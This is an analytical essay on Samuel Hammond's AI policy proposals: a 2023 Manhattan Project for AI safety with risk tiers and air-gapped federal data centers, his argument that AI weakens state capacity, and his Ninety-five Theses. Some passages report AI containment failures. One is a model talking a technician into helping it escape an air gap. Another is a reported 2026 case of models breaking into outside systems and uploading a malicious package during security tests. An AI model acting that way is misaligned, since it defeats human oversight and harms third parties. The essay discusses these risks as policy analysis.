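# Samuel Hammond on state capacity and a Manhattan Project for AI

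## Hammond's 2023 proposal for a Manhattan Project for AI safety

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian-born economist who works in Washington on AI and its effects on government. According to his official biography, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond*, he was once an economist for the Government of Canada, specializing in regional development, and later ran social policy at the Niskanen Center, a think tank where he remains a senior fellow. He is chief economist at the foundation, a think tank that Metacast's *Sam Hammond on getting government ready for AI* (2025) describes as right-leaning and The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption* describes as focused on bridging the cultures of Silicon Valley and Washington. The foundation opened an AI program in April 2023 and renamed it Super Intelligence Policy in November 2026, with Hammond as director. The new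 name uses the term loosely, since Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* counts today's best models as already superintelligent, while the word usually means AI that far exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks.

In *White House Policy on AI*, Hammond (2023) told a House subcommittee that he studies the second-order effects of AI on institutions. Much of that work concerns state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, including its ability to tax, hire, buy, build, monitor and enforce. For example, a law against unsafe AI models achieves little if the agency in charge cannot hire anyone who has trained one.

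Samuel Hammond's essay *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published by Politico in early May 2023, called for a public effort to make AI safe, similar in scale and urgency to the project that built the first atomic bombs. The original Manhattan Project is a famous case of high state capacity. The United States led it during the Second World War, with Britain and Canada taking part, and General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran it. By the essay's count, 129,000 people worked on it at its peak, at sites across the United States and Canada. Hammond gave more detail about his proposal a week later in a longer post, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, which the Foundation for American Innovation published on 15 May.

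OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model two months earlier. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had just moved their date for a "weak" form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system that can compete with a typical college-educated person on most tasks, from about 2040 to 2026. Hammond took the new date seriously. His main fear was the alignment problem, the risk that a very capable AI might pursue goals that conflict with human interests. Nobody knew how to rule that out. He also thought normal government processes were too slow to help, a doubt that recurs in his later work. Others had the same idea that spring. Hammond cited informal endorsements from the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Judea Pearl, and within two weeks Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) had proposed a "San Francisco Project" to solve the technical problem of building safe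 AI.

### The five functions

Hammond wanted the project to begin with coordination among the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They would disclose their plans to officials in confidence and write shared safety protocols, which would slow the race among them. The White House had already invited AI executives to a meeting that month, which Hammond dismissed as "tea and biscuits". He wanted the government to compel the companies to join a public-private venture, with project officials based in the Department of Energy or another civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Neither the essay nor the post names a law that would give officials this power. Cooperation among rivals also raises an antitrust problem, which Hammond recognized two months later in a filing to the White House science office. The filing, *Developing a National AI Strategy* (Hammond,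 2023), suggested letting an agency compel competitors to share safety-related information where competition law would otherwise forbid it.

The venture would then build government-owned data centers, with the companies lending their talent. Each center would have an "air gap", a deliberate disconnection from outside networks, so that a model under test could not get onto the open internet. Hammond suggested that the Energy Department's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office oversee the centers. Protection against theft is a second argument for guarded public sites. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

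As a third function, Hammond's project would require the companies to collaborate on alignment research and to use the secure facilities to train and test any model that posed a safety risk.

The fourth would open large models to outside scientists. Hammond had in mind mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Few researchers outside the companies had unrestricted access to a large model in 2023, and fewer had the computing power for long experiments. Hammond cited a then-recent OpenAI study to show how far the field had to go. OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the explanations, a third of one percent, accounted for at least 80% of what the neuron did, and most of those neurons were uninteresting. Many of the other neurons respond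 to several unrelated things. The method also needs a stronger model to explain a weaker one, so it can't explain the newest model until a stronger one exists. One option was to train models that give up some performance to be easier to interpret, but Hammond saw no company racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on that. Most of the public data centers would therefore serve as what he called a jobs program for interpretability research. Independent groups such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center would help set the agenda, or even run it.

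The last part of the proposal is a computing cloud on which agencies could train models for their own use. Tax and benefit records are too sensitive to put on a contractor's servers, and Hammond expected AI to change the civil service at least as much as the internet had. He also described the cloud as a hedge against "runaway corporate power," because a government that can train its own models depends less on the companies it has to supervise.

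### One training run under the three risk tiers

Hammond proposed three tiers for deciding what the project would control. He modeled them on the rules for biology laboratories, which are stricter for more dangerous organisms.

| Tier | Work it covers | What the company must do | Where training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Low-risk work that uses or extends existing large models, including nearly all commercial products | Nothing new | The company's usual computers |
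| Orange | Medium-risk research, such as models incrementally more powerful than GPT-4 | Disclose plans in confidence, accept safety tests and external audits, keep the weights private | The company's usual computers |
| Red | High-risk research, including the largest training runs | Work under official oversight and join a shared plan for building and testing the most powerful models | Secured, government-owned data centers only |

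Hammond compared Red work to "gain of function" research, in which biologists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it.

Suppose a company in late 2023 sells a legal assistant built on a model it already has. This work is Green, and the company tells nobody about it. The company then plans a successor that will use three times the computation of GPT-4, which puts it in Orange. Before training starts, the company describes the plan to project officials, who keep it from competitors. It trains the model in its own data center, and outside auditors test the result. The weights stay private so that no one can download the model and remove its safeguards.

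The next run is fifty times larger again, and officials class it as Red. The company's engineers still do the training, but in an air-gapped federal building with officials watching. Testers then push the model to its limits to look for deception or power-seeking. The companies in the venture jointly plan which Red models to build and how to test them. A firm outside the venture could not start a run this large, but it would still have to make the same disclosures, because Hammond wanted the disclosure rules to bind every AI company under US jurisdiction.

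Hammond gave no rule for when a Red model may be released, and he did not say who decides. The outline of his conversation that month with the journalist Robert Wright, in *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Wright, 2023), describes him as happy to let GPT-4 plug-ins proliferate "but not GPT-5". This position fits his tiers but does not answer either question about release.

He also left the borders between tiers to be negotiated with expert advice. A compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a run falls under a rule, could stand in for dangerous capability, and officials would lower it whenever someone found a more efficient way to train. The July filing proposes a threshold of 10^26 operations, above which a company would have to register a run in advance and accept outside audits. Google's PaLM, the largest model of 2022, took 2.5×10^24, and estimates for GPT-4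 were around 10^25. The threshold is thus about ten times GPT-4's estimated compute, so the threefold successor described above, an Orange project under the May proposal, would not have had to be registered under the July one. The filing is also milder about a joint venture. Hammond wanted to compel one at once in May, but in July he wrote that one "may become prudent" as AGI came within reach.

Even the Orange tier would require more than the federal government has ordered so far. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 creating a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them.

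### Why pay for models no company would build

Hammond's case is mainly economic. He wanted the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for private firms. A company trains a model it expects to sell. If a training run would cost thirty times what the product could earn, the company waits until chips get cheaper or customers pay more, so people learn what such a model can do only when it is about to go on sale. A government has no shareholders, so it can pay for the run now and get warning years before companies sell the same model to everyone.

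Some experiments would also never be profitable. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had suggested deliberately training models to behave badly, so that researchers could study how the failures arise and whether tests catch them. Hammond thought this too risky for a private firm. Such research is a public good because everyone benefits from the knowledge, so nobody has much reason to fund it alone. Hammond (2025) made the same kind of argument beyond AI in *The State of U.S. Science and Technology*, telling a House committee that federal science funding is indispensable to American competitiveness.

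Hammond cited costs to argue that the project was affordable. An upper estimate for training GPT-4 was $200 million. The Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's dollars, enough for about 120 training runs of that size. He thought his project would need only several billion dollars. For $4 billion, it could have paid for 20 such runs.

The aim, however, was to go well past GPT-4, which would use up the money faster. In the July filing, Hammond estimated that the next doubling of model performance would raise training costs by a factor of 10 to 100. Spent on a single run, $24 billion would buy slightly more than two doublings if the factor is 10, but only about one if it is 100. That would still have been a real look ahead in 2023, though a shorter one than the figure of 120 suggests. The comparison also makes the proposal look more favorable than it should, because the $200 million covers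 only a training run, while the Manhattan Project's total includes the factories. Adjusting only for prices also understates the scale of the wartime effort, which in its peak year took about 0.4% of US GDP, a share equal to roughly $110 billion in 2023. These calculations apply to 2023, and private spending on AI has long since outgrown them.

Hammond conceded that a government training models at the limit to study their dangers might directly produce the kind of superintelligence that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky expects to kill everyone. He still preferred to test under controlled conditions for a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in ability as an AI improves itself, because staff might then catch an unfriendly system in the act. If alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, he wrote, "we're either dead anyway" or the project will produce solid grounds for shutting AI development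 down.

The reply is weaker than it looks because "dead anyway" ignores timing. The project is meant to build these models years before companies could afford them, so a containment failure would bring the disaster forward by those same years. Hammond's case therefore rests on the air gap, which blocks only network access. It would not stop a model from talking a technician into helping it, or stop a spy on the staff. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, recounts the philosopher Toby Ord's finding that Soviet espionage got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that even with protection on the level of Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory, key ideas about powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. A leak would shorten the head start that the public money was supposed to buy.

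Despite these objections, the idea is still defensible for models a step or so beyond the commercial frontier. Companies would build those soon anyway, and it seems better for them to appear first in a guarded building than in a product. The idea is much harder to defend for training runs that push "the scaling laws to their limit", which Hammond also wanted. (Scaling laws are the regular patterns by which models improve as developers add computation and data.) Those runs would bring the largest and least predictable jumps in ability, and containment is least proven for them.

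### Why not a pause, or ordinary regulation

The main rival proposal in May 2023 was an immediate six-month moratorium on training large models. An open letter signed by Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak had called for it, according to the summary of Hammond's article on American Affairs' *Samuel Hammond* page. Hammond thought a pause unrealistic and possibly harmful. He argued that understanding of how AI might go wrong was immature and would improve mainly through tests on larger models, which a pause would prevent anyone from building. This was also why he chose the wartime name, since the Manhattan Project "didn't seek to decelerate the construction of atomic weaponry, but to master it."

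Still, the two proposals are more alike than Hammond made them sound. Under the Red tier, no private company could train a model above the threshold on its own premises while the threshold remained in force. For companies, this would be a pause on independent frontier training with no six-month limit, though Hammond's proposal also provided a place where the work could continue.

Hammond considered regulation backward-looking and slow. A US agency that wants a new rule normally publishes a draft, collects public comments, revises the draft and then often defends the result in court, and he thought AI would advance too quickly for that process. He also expected the rules themselves to be wrong. The European Union was then considering a ban on unlicensed language models that would reach beyond its borders. He thought the ban would stifle open-source research and delay useful products, while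 criminals with downloaded models would ignore it. In the United States, he expected the industries with the most to lose from AI to capture the process and steer it toward issues such as music royalties and away from catastrophic risks. He therefore proposed a project with a mission and a leader, outside the usual regulatory process. He wanted the leader to have the tenacity of Groves, whose top-down style he likened to that of a modern tech chief executive.

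Yet mandatory disclosure, audits and a ban on private Red work are regulation in the ordinary sense, and someone would have to write and enforce the rules. Hammond was more open about this in the July filing, where he reserved licensing and registration of training runs for systems that pose measurable risks to life and wanted current products left largely alone. He objected to broad rules made slowly. He accepted a narrow rule for a handful of companies, run by an agency free to change it, provided that such an agency could exist.

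### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Hammond admitted from the start that "the Manhattan Project analogy is not perfect". He said the goal was in some ways the opposite, to prevent unimaginable destruction rather than make it possible. The name has since caused trouble because people with quite different aims use it. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, noted that people were asking for a Manhattan Project either to advance AI or to keep it within guardrails. Hammond's proposal would do some of both by building stronger models to learn how to control them, but it is not the race to AGI against China that a congressional commission recommended in 2024.

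In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She names the Manhattan Project framing, command and control, and safety as three aspects that analysts have examined too little. She grants that the analogy helps in one way, by drawing attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person, whether a president with sole authority to launch or a chief executive who releases a model. But a warhead kills when someone fires it, whereas a released model does its damage later, in the hands of many users. A secure site of the kind Hammond proposes can contain a model during testing but not after its public release, which his tiers do not cover. Gibbons also wants to create "space and time" for the government to deal with the threats, whereas Hammond took from the 1940s a lesson about speed.

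Whether such differences matter depends on what the analogy is for. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the uses do not need the two technologies to be alike. The comparison can supply concepts, warn of approaches that failed, or make an ambitious proposal respectable enough to discuss. Hammond's most prominent use is the last. He wanted Washington to think about AI on the scale of a war effort, and for that purpose it hardly matters that AI is a general-purpose technology and a bomb is not. That difference is the main objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*.

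Hammond also drew practical guidance from the Manhattan Project, which is useful only where the two cases are alike. They are alike in one respect. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a nuclear explosion and a large language model both require finite physical inputs, and the compute threshold depends on this because officials can count chips much as they can account for uranium. The precedent gives less support to his hopes for international control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed something like the safety tiers and wanted a world body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency to enforce them. Hammond preferred to build the system at home first, since the agency's origins lay in the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which had itself grown out of the Manhattan Project. But that report proposed an international monopoly over all dangerous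 nuclear work, and the resulting plan failed. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The agency opened only in 1957, with weaker powers, after the United States and the Soviet Union had both built hydrogen bombs.

The largest difference is ownership. Adam Tooze (2026), a contributing editor at the Financial Times, makes this point in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"), a column that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic. The Manhattan Project was a model of state-led industrial policy, while AI developed inside private companies, out of search engines and advertising algorithms. Groves could hire DuPont to build reactors for a product that only the government wanted, whereas Hammond's officials would have to begin by taking plans, staff and models from companies that already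 had customers.

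## Why Hammond expects AI to weaken government

Three months after proposing a Manhattan Project for AI safety, which would need a government able to run it, Hammond began to argue that AI would weaken governments. He did so in *AI and Leviathan*, a three-part essay published by the Foundation for American Innovation between 23 August and 11 September 2023. Leviathan is the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for a state strong enough to keep the peace among its subjects. Hammond examined what happens to institutions when everyone has AI, whereas most writing on AI safety is about what AI will do directly, such as take jobs or escape human control.

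The essay opens by imagining cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothing. People could get used to life without privacy or line their walls with lead, or the state could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's eyewear. People could not all agree to avoid the glasses, because each person gains from a pair whatever the others do. Hammond compares this to printing in England, where press controls all but collapsed in 1643, during the civil war, and cheap print helped religious radicals find one another and organize against the Church. He grants that the war had many causes but thinks disruptive technology was the main one.

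### States and transaction costs

The second part of the essay takes its mechanism from Ronald Coase, the economist who asked why companies exist. A carmaker could buy every part and every hour of labor from outsiders, but it would have to find them, haggle with them, monitor them and sometimes sue them. When these transaction costs are high, it is cheaper to hire staff and give orders.

Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A few neighbors of a smoky factory could negotiate with its owner over the air, but thousands would never reach a deal, so a government taxes the smoke. Governments also set time zones and units of measurement so that people don't have to agree on them case by case. States that take on far too much or too little eventually face angry bondholders or revolts, or disintegrate as the Soviet Union did. On this view, the size of a state depends on how hard it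 is for people to bargain with and monitor one another, not on a principle about the right size. AI is about to change how hard those things are.

A hypothetical example shows why the direction of the change is uncertain. Suppose a city inspects restaurants for $100 each. A private rating service could do it for $60, but diners would spend another $70 working out which raters are honest, so the city is cheaper. If AI cuts that $70 to $20, the private service costs $80 in total and replaces the city's inspections. But if the city also uses AI and cuts its cost from $100 to $70, it remains cheaper and keeps the job.

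The historical study that Hammond cites suggests that technology can make government bigger. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905, comparing places that railroads and telegraph lines reached at different times. Where officials were hard to monitor, the state stayed small and ran on personal trust. The bureaucracy grew once politicians could monitor distant officials. Hammond accepts that AI could have the same effect, with regulators writing minutely detailed rules for things they previously could not see.

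Hammond expects AI to cause "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society" for two reasons. The private sector adopts AI much faster than government agencies do, and constitutional rights restrain governments more than companies. For example, the Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse a nearly infallible lie detector. Federal law also stops employers from requiring such tests, but an employer could secretly run the software on a video of a worker's face. The most invasive monitoring would therefore move to private bodies.

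*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) gives the point about adoption some support. It describes states that hold formal authority over digital systems but lack the technical means to exercise it. This problem is often worst in the Global South. The constitutional point is weaker, because a government can buy or subpoena much of what companies collect. AI also makes the state's own surveillance cheaper, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) stresses, and democracies buy the equipment too.

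Another problem is that "the rest of society" includes both technology companies and ordinary citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states came to serve their people partly because they needed them as workers, soldiers and officials. If AI can fill those roles, states need their people less. A government could then lose power to a few companies while gaining power over everyone else, and "net weakening" would poorly describe what most people experienced.

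### From taxis to courts, defense and taxes

Hammond uses taxis as an example of a public function going private. Cities licensed cabs partly because a passenger at the curb had no good way to judge a driver. Phones made it easy to find a car, see the price and check the driver's ratings. According to the third part of *AI and Leviathan*, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Hammond concludes that competing private platforms took over governing the market from a public commission.

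Trips did shift to Uber, but the commission licenses Uber's drivers and cars too. In 2018 the city froze most new licenses for ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers. It kept its authority over the industry, though it lost much of the job of vouching for quality.

Hammond expects the same process to reach far beyond transport. His model is the airport, where people accept searches and face scans they would resent on the street. Private organizations can exclude people and are less bound to respect individual rights, and competition gives customers some reason to trust these organizations. He imagines private arbitrators, product-safety ratings that replace government inspectors, and neighborhoods with their own drones and face recognition. In his scenario, even large state projects go to contractors by the late 2030s.

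But taxi rides are unusually easy to privatize. The rider pays for the trip, gets nearly all the benefit, knows within minutes whether it was any good and can use another app tomorrow. Courts share some of these features. Two companies can agree to send a contract dispute to an arbitrator, and more would do so if an AI judge could read all the evidence and rule in an afternoon, as Hammond predicts. But if the loser refuses to pay, the winner needs a public court to enforce the award, and criminal cases can't depend on the defendant agreeing to arbitration. AI could take a large share of commercial cases out of the courts without replacing the state's power to enforce rulings.

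The comparison fails for national defense. Hammond himself considers defense and basic legal institutions close to pure public goods, which protect people whether or not they pay. A gated community can sell patrols to its residents, but it cannot sell a missile shield that covers only subscribers. Hammond gave up the anarchism of his teens because small competing jurisdictions are open to conquest, so they merge and make treaties until they resemble the states they replaced. In his scenario for the 2040s, strong states conquer failed neighbors, so he does not seem to expect AI to remove the threat of conquest.

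AI would have to weaken taxation by some means other than competition, because people can't choose a different tax collector. Hammond predicts that audits will collapse in the early 2030s as income moves from labor to capital and AI accountants make everyone's returns more complicated. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), a later paper he wrote with the public administration scholar Justin Bullock and Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, is less pessimistic. The three note that the US tax agency has a high audit rate for low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because its software can handle only simple returns. Better AI could handle the complicated finances of the rich.

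It is less certain whether a tax agency would use such a tool well. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model flagged bogus firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the flags. This supports Hammond's theory better than the taxis do, because the department had the technology but its procedures kept it from using the results.

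### The narrow corridor

Hammond does not welcome a weaker state. He borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives when a strong state and a strong society balance each other. Outside the corridor, the state is either strong enough to crush dissent or too weak to protect anyone. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is decentralized and free, with Afghanistan, where a weak state left an opening for the Taliban to supply order. He argues that individual rights arose along with strong central governments, so shrinking the state may well shrink freedom too.

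In Hammond's scenario, by the 2040s countries have become police states or Gulf-style monarchies, failed states, or open societies with digital governments like Estonia's. Only the open societies stay in the corridor. The United States "would be a failed state but for its archipelago of micro-jurisdictions", and its army mostly deals with threats at home. Hammond presents this as the default path if government barely changes, but he thinks leaders can still avoid it.

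The two ways out of the corridor are also connected, because a government that feels it is losing control might jump straight to repression. After nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States built a surveillance and screening apparatus that is still in place. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and he notes that fear of flying plausibly caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year. Misuse of AI may be just as rare and provoke just as large a response.

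The 2025 paper treats the two dangers more evenly than the essay did. AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan" by improving surveillance, or an "absent Leviathan" if individuals and private groups adopt it faster than the state does. Much depends on legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how well a state can see what it governs. Electronic payments helped India suppress black markets, but Bitcoin gave money launderers new options. Bullock and colleagues expect a similar arms race as AI makes it easier for officials to monitor people and for people to avoid being monitored.

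They also consider how AI could change the state itself. AI agents could take over decisions that need judgment, then reshape whole agencies, and finally change how voters express their wishes. An agency that runs largely on one system may be faster and more consistent, but it could put control in very few hands. The proposed remedies include privacy technology, human officials working alongside AI, and personal AI "twins" that represent citizens when they lack the time. These remedies are sensible but broad, and the paper gives no way to measure how close a country is to either edge of the corridor.

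In *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, Bullock says that bad actors will outmaneuver a government that adopts AI too slowly, but that adopting it too fast with too few safeguards invites surveillance. Hammond has moved in the same direction. In *The Narrow Path*, a podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, he said that AI strengthens the state and society simultaneously and that some kind of surveillance state is probably inevitable. Those views are hard to reconcile with a simple forecast of weaker government. They leave intact the 2023 argument's claim that AI will change the capabilities of people and agencies faster than laws and procedures can adjust.

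### Flooded courts and perfect enforcement

Hammond discussed two opposite forms of the mismatch in February 2026 on *ForeCast*, the podcast of the research group Forethought. One is a "distributed denial of service" problem for courts and regulators. The phrase comes from computer security, where attackers disable a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. If a lawsuit that took a lawyer ten hours to draft now takes software a minute, but a judge still needs a day to deal with it, the queue grows even if every suit is honest. Courts could use AI to sort and summarize filings, but that only helps until judges become the bottleneck. *AI and Leviathan* had already predicted that floods of AI-assisted suits would push civil cases into private arbitration.

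The other form is perfect enforcement, which Forethought's outline of the episode calls "effectively totalitarian" when applied to existing laws. Bullock and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who often roll slowly through stop signs at empty intersections. The law forbids this, but traffic officers decide when it matters. Tesla's self-driving software learned the habit from human drivers, and in 2022 the US road-safety regulator had the company recall it. The regulator could see every rolling stop the software made, so a rule that people had lived with comfortably became absolute. If cameras and AI did the same for every minor offense, citizens would face a far harsher legal code without any new laws. More hopefully, legislators might then have to repair rules that only worked because nobody fully enforced them.

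A government could suffer from both at once, swamped in the offices that must answer filings and overbearing in those that watch cameras.

Hammond's model for a way out is Estonia's "government-as-API", which the interview presents as a pattern for the AI era. An API is an interface through which one program requests data or services from another, so a citizen's software could deal with a public agency directly instead of sending a form for an official to read. This would help agencies handle the volume of requests, but it would not settle which laws deserve strict enforcement. Estonia is also a small country without America's layers of federal, state and local government.

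Hammond also suggested that states after AGI might look more like Dubai than Denmark. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that the United Arab Emirates is a much bleaker model for the future because it is probably supporting a militia in Sudan's civil war. Hammond's 2023 scenario grouped Gulf-style monarchies with police states, outside the corridor.

### Regime change and Congress

In his Ninety-five Theses of 2024, Hammond says he expects an "intelligence explosion", a rapid burst of AI improvement, to bring state collapse or a change of regime even in the best case. He notes that farming, printing and industry all came with regime change to varying degrees. He calls such transitions package deals. Industrial capitalism, for example, brought big government, and he thinks the institutions that follow AI are unlikely to have much continuity with liberal democracy. He adds that spreading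 AI as widely as possible could even hasten an AI Leviathan, if the resulting harms led people to demand surveillance.

Hammond therefore wants "firmware-level" reform, meaning changes to the basic rules for how government hires, buys, writes regulations and organizes agencies. He thinks adding new software to the old procedures would not be enough. He also objects to extra layers of review for agencies that want to use AI, such as those in a Biden administration directive, because he believes delay raises the risk of systemic failure. He writes that Congress will need to pass laws at a rate not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency.

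The writer Zvi Mowshowitz answered the theses one by one and agreed with much of this, including the claim that human-level AI agents would destabilize most American institutions. He disagreed with Hammond about Congress, arguing that it cannot keep up and that nobody should plan as if it will. In his view, Congress needs to get a few big things right and let the rest of the government react largely without it. He also suspected that having no rules for agencies' use of AI would make systemic failure inevitable.

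Mowshowitz's plan is more realistic about Congress. Transformer reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress and none was law. But Mowshowitz's plan relies on agencies acting quickly and competently once Congress has empowered them, and Hammond thinks those agencies are failing, so one of the few big things would have to be reforming government itself.

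Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, doubt the whole pattern. They argue that liberal societies have outlasted similar predictions of crisis because markets and democracy can correct course in ways pessimists underestimate. History is consistent with both views, since liberal democracies survived industrialization, but only after building welfare states and large bureaucracies that an early Victorian would hardly have recognized.

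### The forecasts for 2024 to 2027

The third part of *AI and Leviathan* includes dated forecasts, which Hammond called informed speculation. The first batch runs to the end of 2027, so most of its period had passed by December 2026.

Hammond was right that science would start to accelerate, and if anything he was too cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

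Hammond's prediction about runaway agents was close. His essay predicted that several "weakly agentic" AIs would leak onto the internet and infect computers, reminding experts of the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. But the models did not copy themselves from machine to machine as a worm does. The incidents are also in tension with his forecast for 2028 to 2031 that the biggest models will prove "eminently controllable."

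Hammond's economic forecast has been less accurate. He expected AI to automate a lot of office work, with an effect like the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. That is a serious loss for one group but, as the title indicates, not a general wave of layoffs.

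Hammond also predicted a global rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications. This has not happened, and private companies still own most of the computing behind frontier models. Even the trillion-yuan (about $138 billion) Chinese program he described on *The Narrow Path* builds data centers for the country's tech companies.

His prediction that the vast majority of online content would be synthetic is harder to score, because nobody has a reliable count and much work is now partly human and partly AI. In late November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution. Hollywood and the press fought AI companies, as he expected, but also did business with them. Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in 2025, a year after News Corp licensed its journalism to OpenAI.

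Nearly all of these forecasts are about technology and markets. The forecasts that would test his theory of government are for 2032 to 2035. In them, regulators lose track of the economy, audits collapse and courts send their cases elsewhere.

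## What the Ninety-five Theses ask government to do about AI companies

Hammond published "Ninety-five theses on AI" in May 2024 on his newsletter, Second Best. The number comes from Martin Luther's theses of 1517, which set off the Reformation. Hammond sorted his theses into ten groups. Most are a single sentence without a supporting argument, so readers have to work out his reasoning or look for it in his other writing. Parts I, II, V and VI are mostly about AI companies and how the government should treat them, while Parts VII and VIII contain his predictions of regime change. In his reply, Mowshowitz counted 71 theses he agreed with, 23 he disagreed with and one he could not place. He put his agreement closer to 60% for the nontrivial theses, because Hammond had worded some of them as near-certainties.

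Hammond wants the government to watch a few frontier labs closely, pass few other laws about AI, and deregulate most of the rest of the economy. He writes that a person can doubt the value of most AI regulation and still favor oversight of the companies that might build AGI. Mowshowitz strongly agreed, and thought that targeted rules plus broad deregulation would be the right policy even without AI.

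### How the oversight would work

The oversight starts with a compute threshold. Before a training run begins, a company can estimate how many arithmetic operations it will take, so officials can ask about the run without having to judge what the model will be able to do. Only a few companies can afford the largest runs, so a high threshold exempts everyone else. This approach relies on the assumption, in Part IV, that the most dangerous models will be so expensive that only large companies can train them, "at least initially."

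Congress had passed no law requiring companies to report such runs. Hammond therefore supported using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. President Biden had already invoked it in an October 2023 executive order. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the run, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any above a threshold of 10^20 operations per second, which is fast enough to finish a 10^26 run in about twelve days at full speed.

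Hammond's argument for the act does not depend on AGI being near. If a lab's next model is ordinary, the company has only had to do some paperwork, but if the model can break into power grids, officials have had time to prepare. Mowshowitz added that the government can't be confident that AGI is far away without knowing what the labs are doing. He would have preferred a new law, and supported the act partly because no better option was available.

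Hammond also defended safety tests and disclosures for training runs that cost more than $100 million. Critics call such rules regulatory capture, meaning that large companies welcome them because small rivals can't afford to comply. But a $2 million testing program would add only 2% to the cost of the cheapest run covered. Mowshowitz granted that requirements could in theory grow to cost tens of millions, but thought companies had more reason to worry about failing the tests than about paying for them. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) is less sure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, she compares the audits and evaluations in a similar OpenAI plan to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it enters the frontier tier. How much this burden matters depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

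The act also had a political weakness, since a president can revoke an order as easily as sign one. Part V states that it "genuinely isn't obvious" whether Trump or Biden would be better for existential risk from AI. Hammond added that people who expect AI to go badly by default should lean toward Trump, because his behavior is harder to predict and so offers more chance of a different outcome. Mowshowitz preferred Biden, largely because Trump had pledged to repeal the 2023 order. Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the compulsory reports ended.

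### Regulating the technology or its uses

Hammond thinks it is less market-friendly than it sounds to regulate what people do with AI and leave the technology alone, as many people in Washington favor. If ten thousand employers use one model to sort job applications, a rule about hiring software would create paperwork for all of them, while a rule about the model would apply only to its developer. He cites the European Union's AI Act as an example of the broader approach of regulating uses. Mowshowitz went further, predicting that a government set on policing uses would end up watching everyone.

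The European law both sets rules for risky uses such as hiring and presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Hammond's approach is narrower partly because he leaves lesser risks, such as deepfakes, to defensive technology and to institutions adapting. A cheap model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as an expensive one, and a lab's safety tests won't show how an employer will use the model. Khan notes that OpenAI's plan, which is similarly confined to catastrophic risks, omits privacy, discrimination and fraud, the concerns behind most AI regulation.

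In Part II, Hammond explains why he is reluctant to legislate more widely. He thinks a comprehensive statute would be unwise while the basic categories are still changing, because it would fix today's industry in place, and that officials need discretion instead. He also believes that old laws obstruct the commercial use of AI more than new AI laws do. For instance, a state rule that only a licensed professional may sign a document also bars software from signing it, though nobody wrote the rule with AI in mind. Mowshowitz broadly agreed but warned that a slow government can't wait long for the categories to settle.

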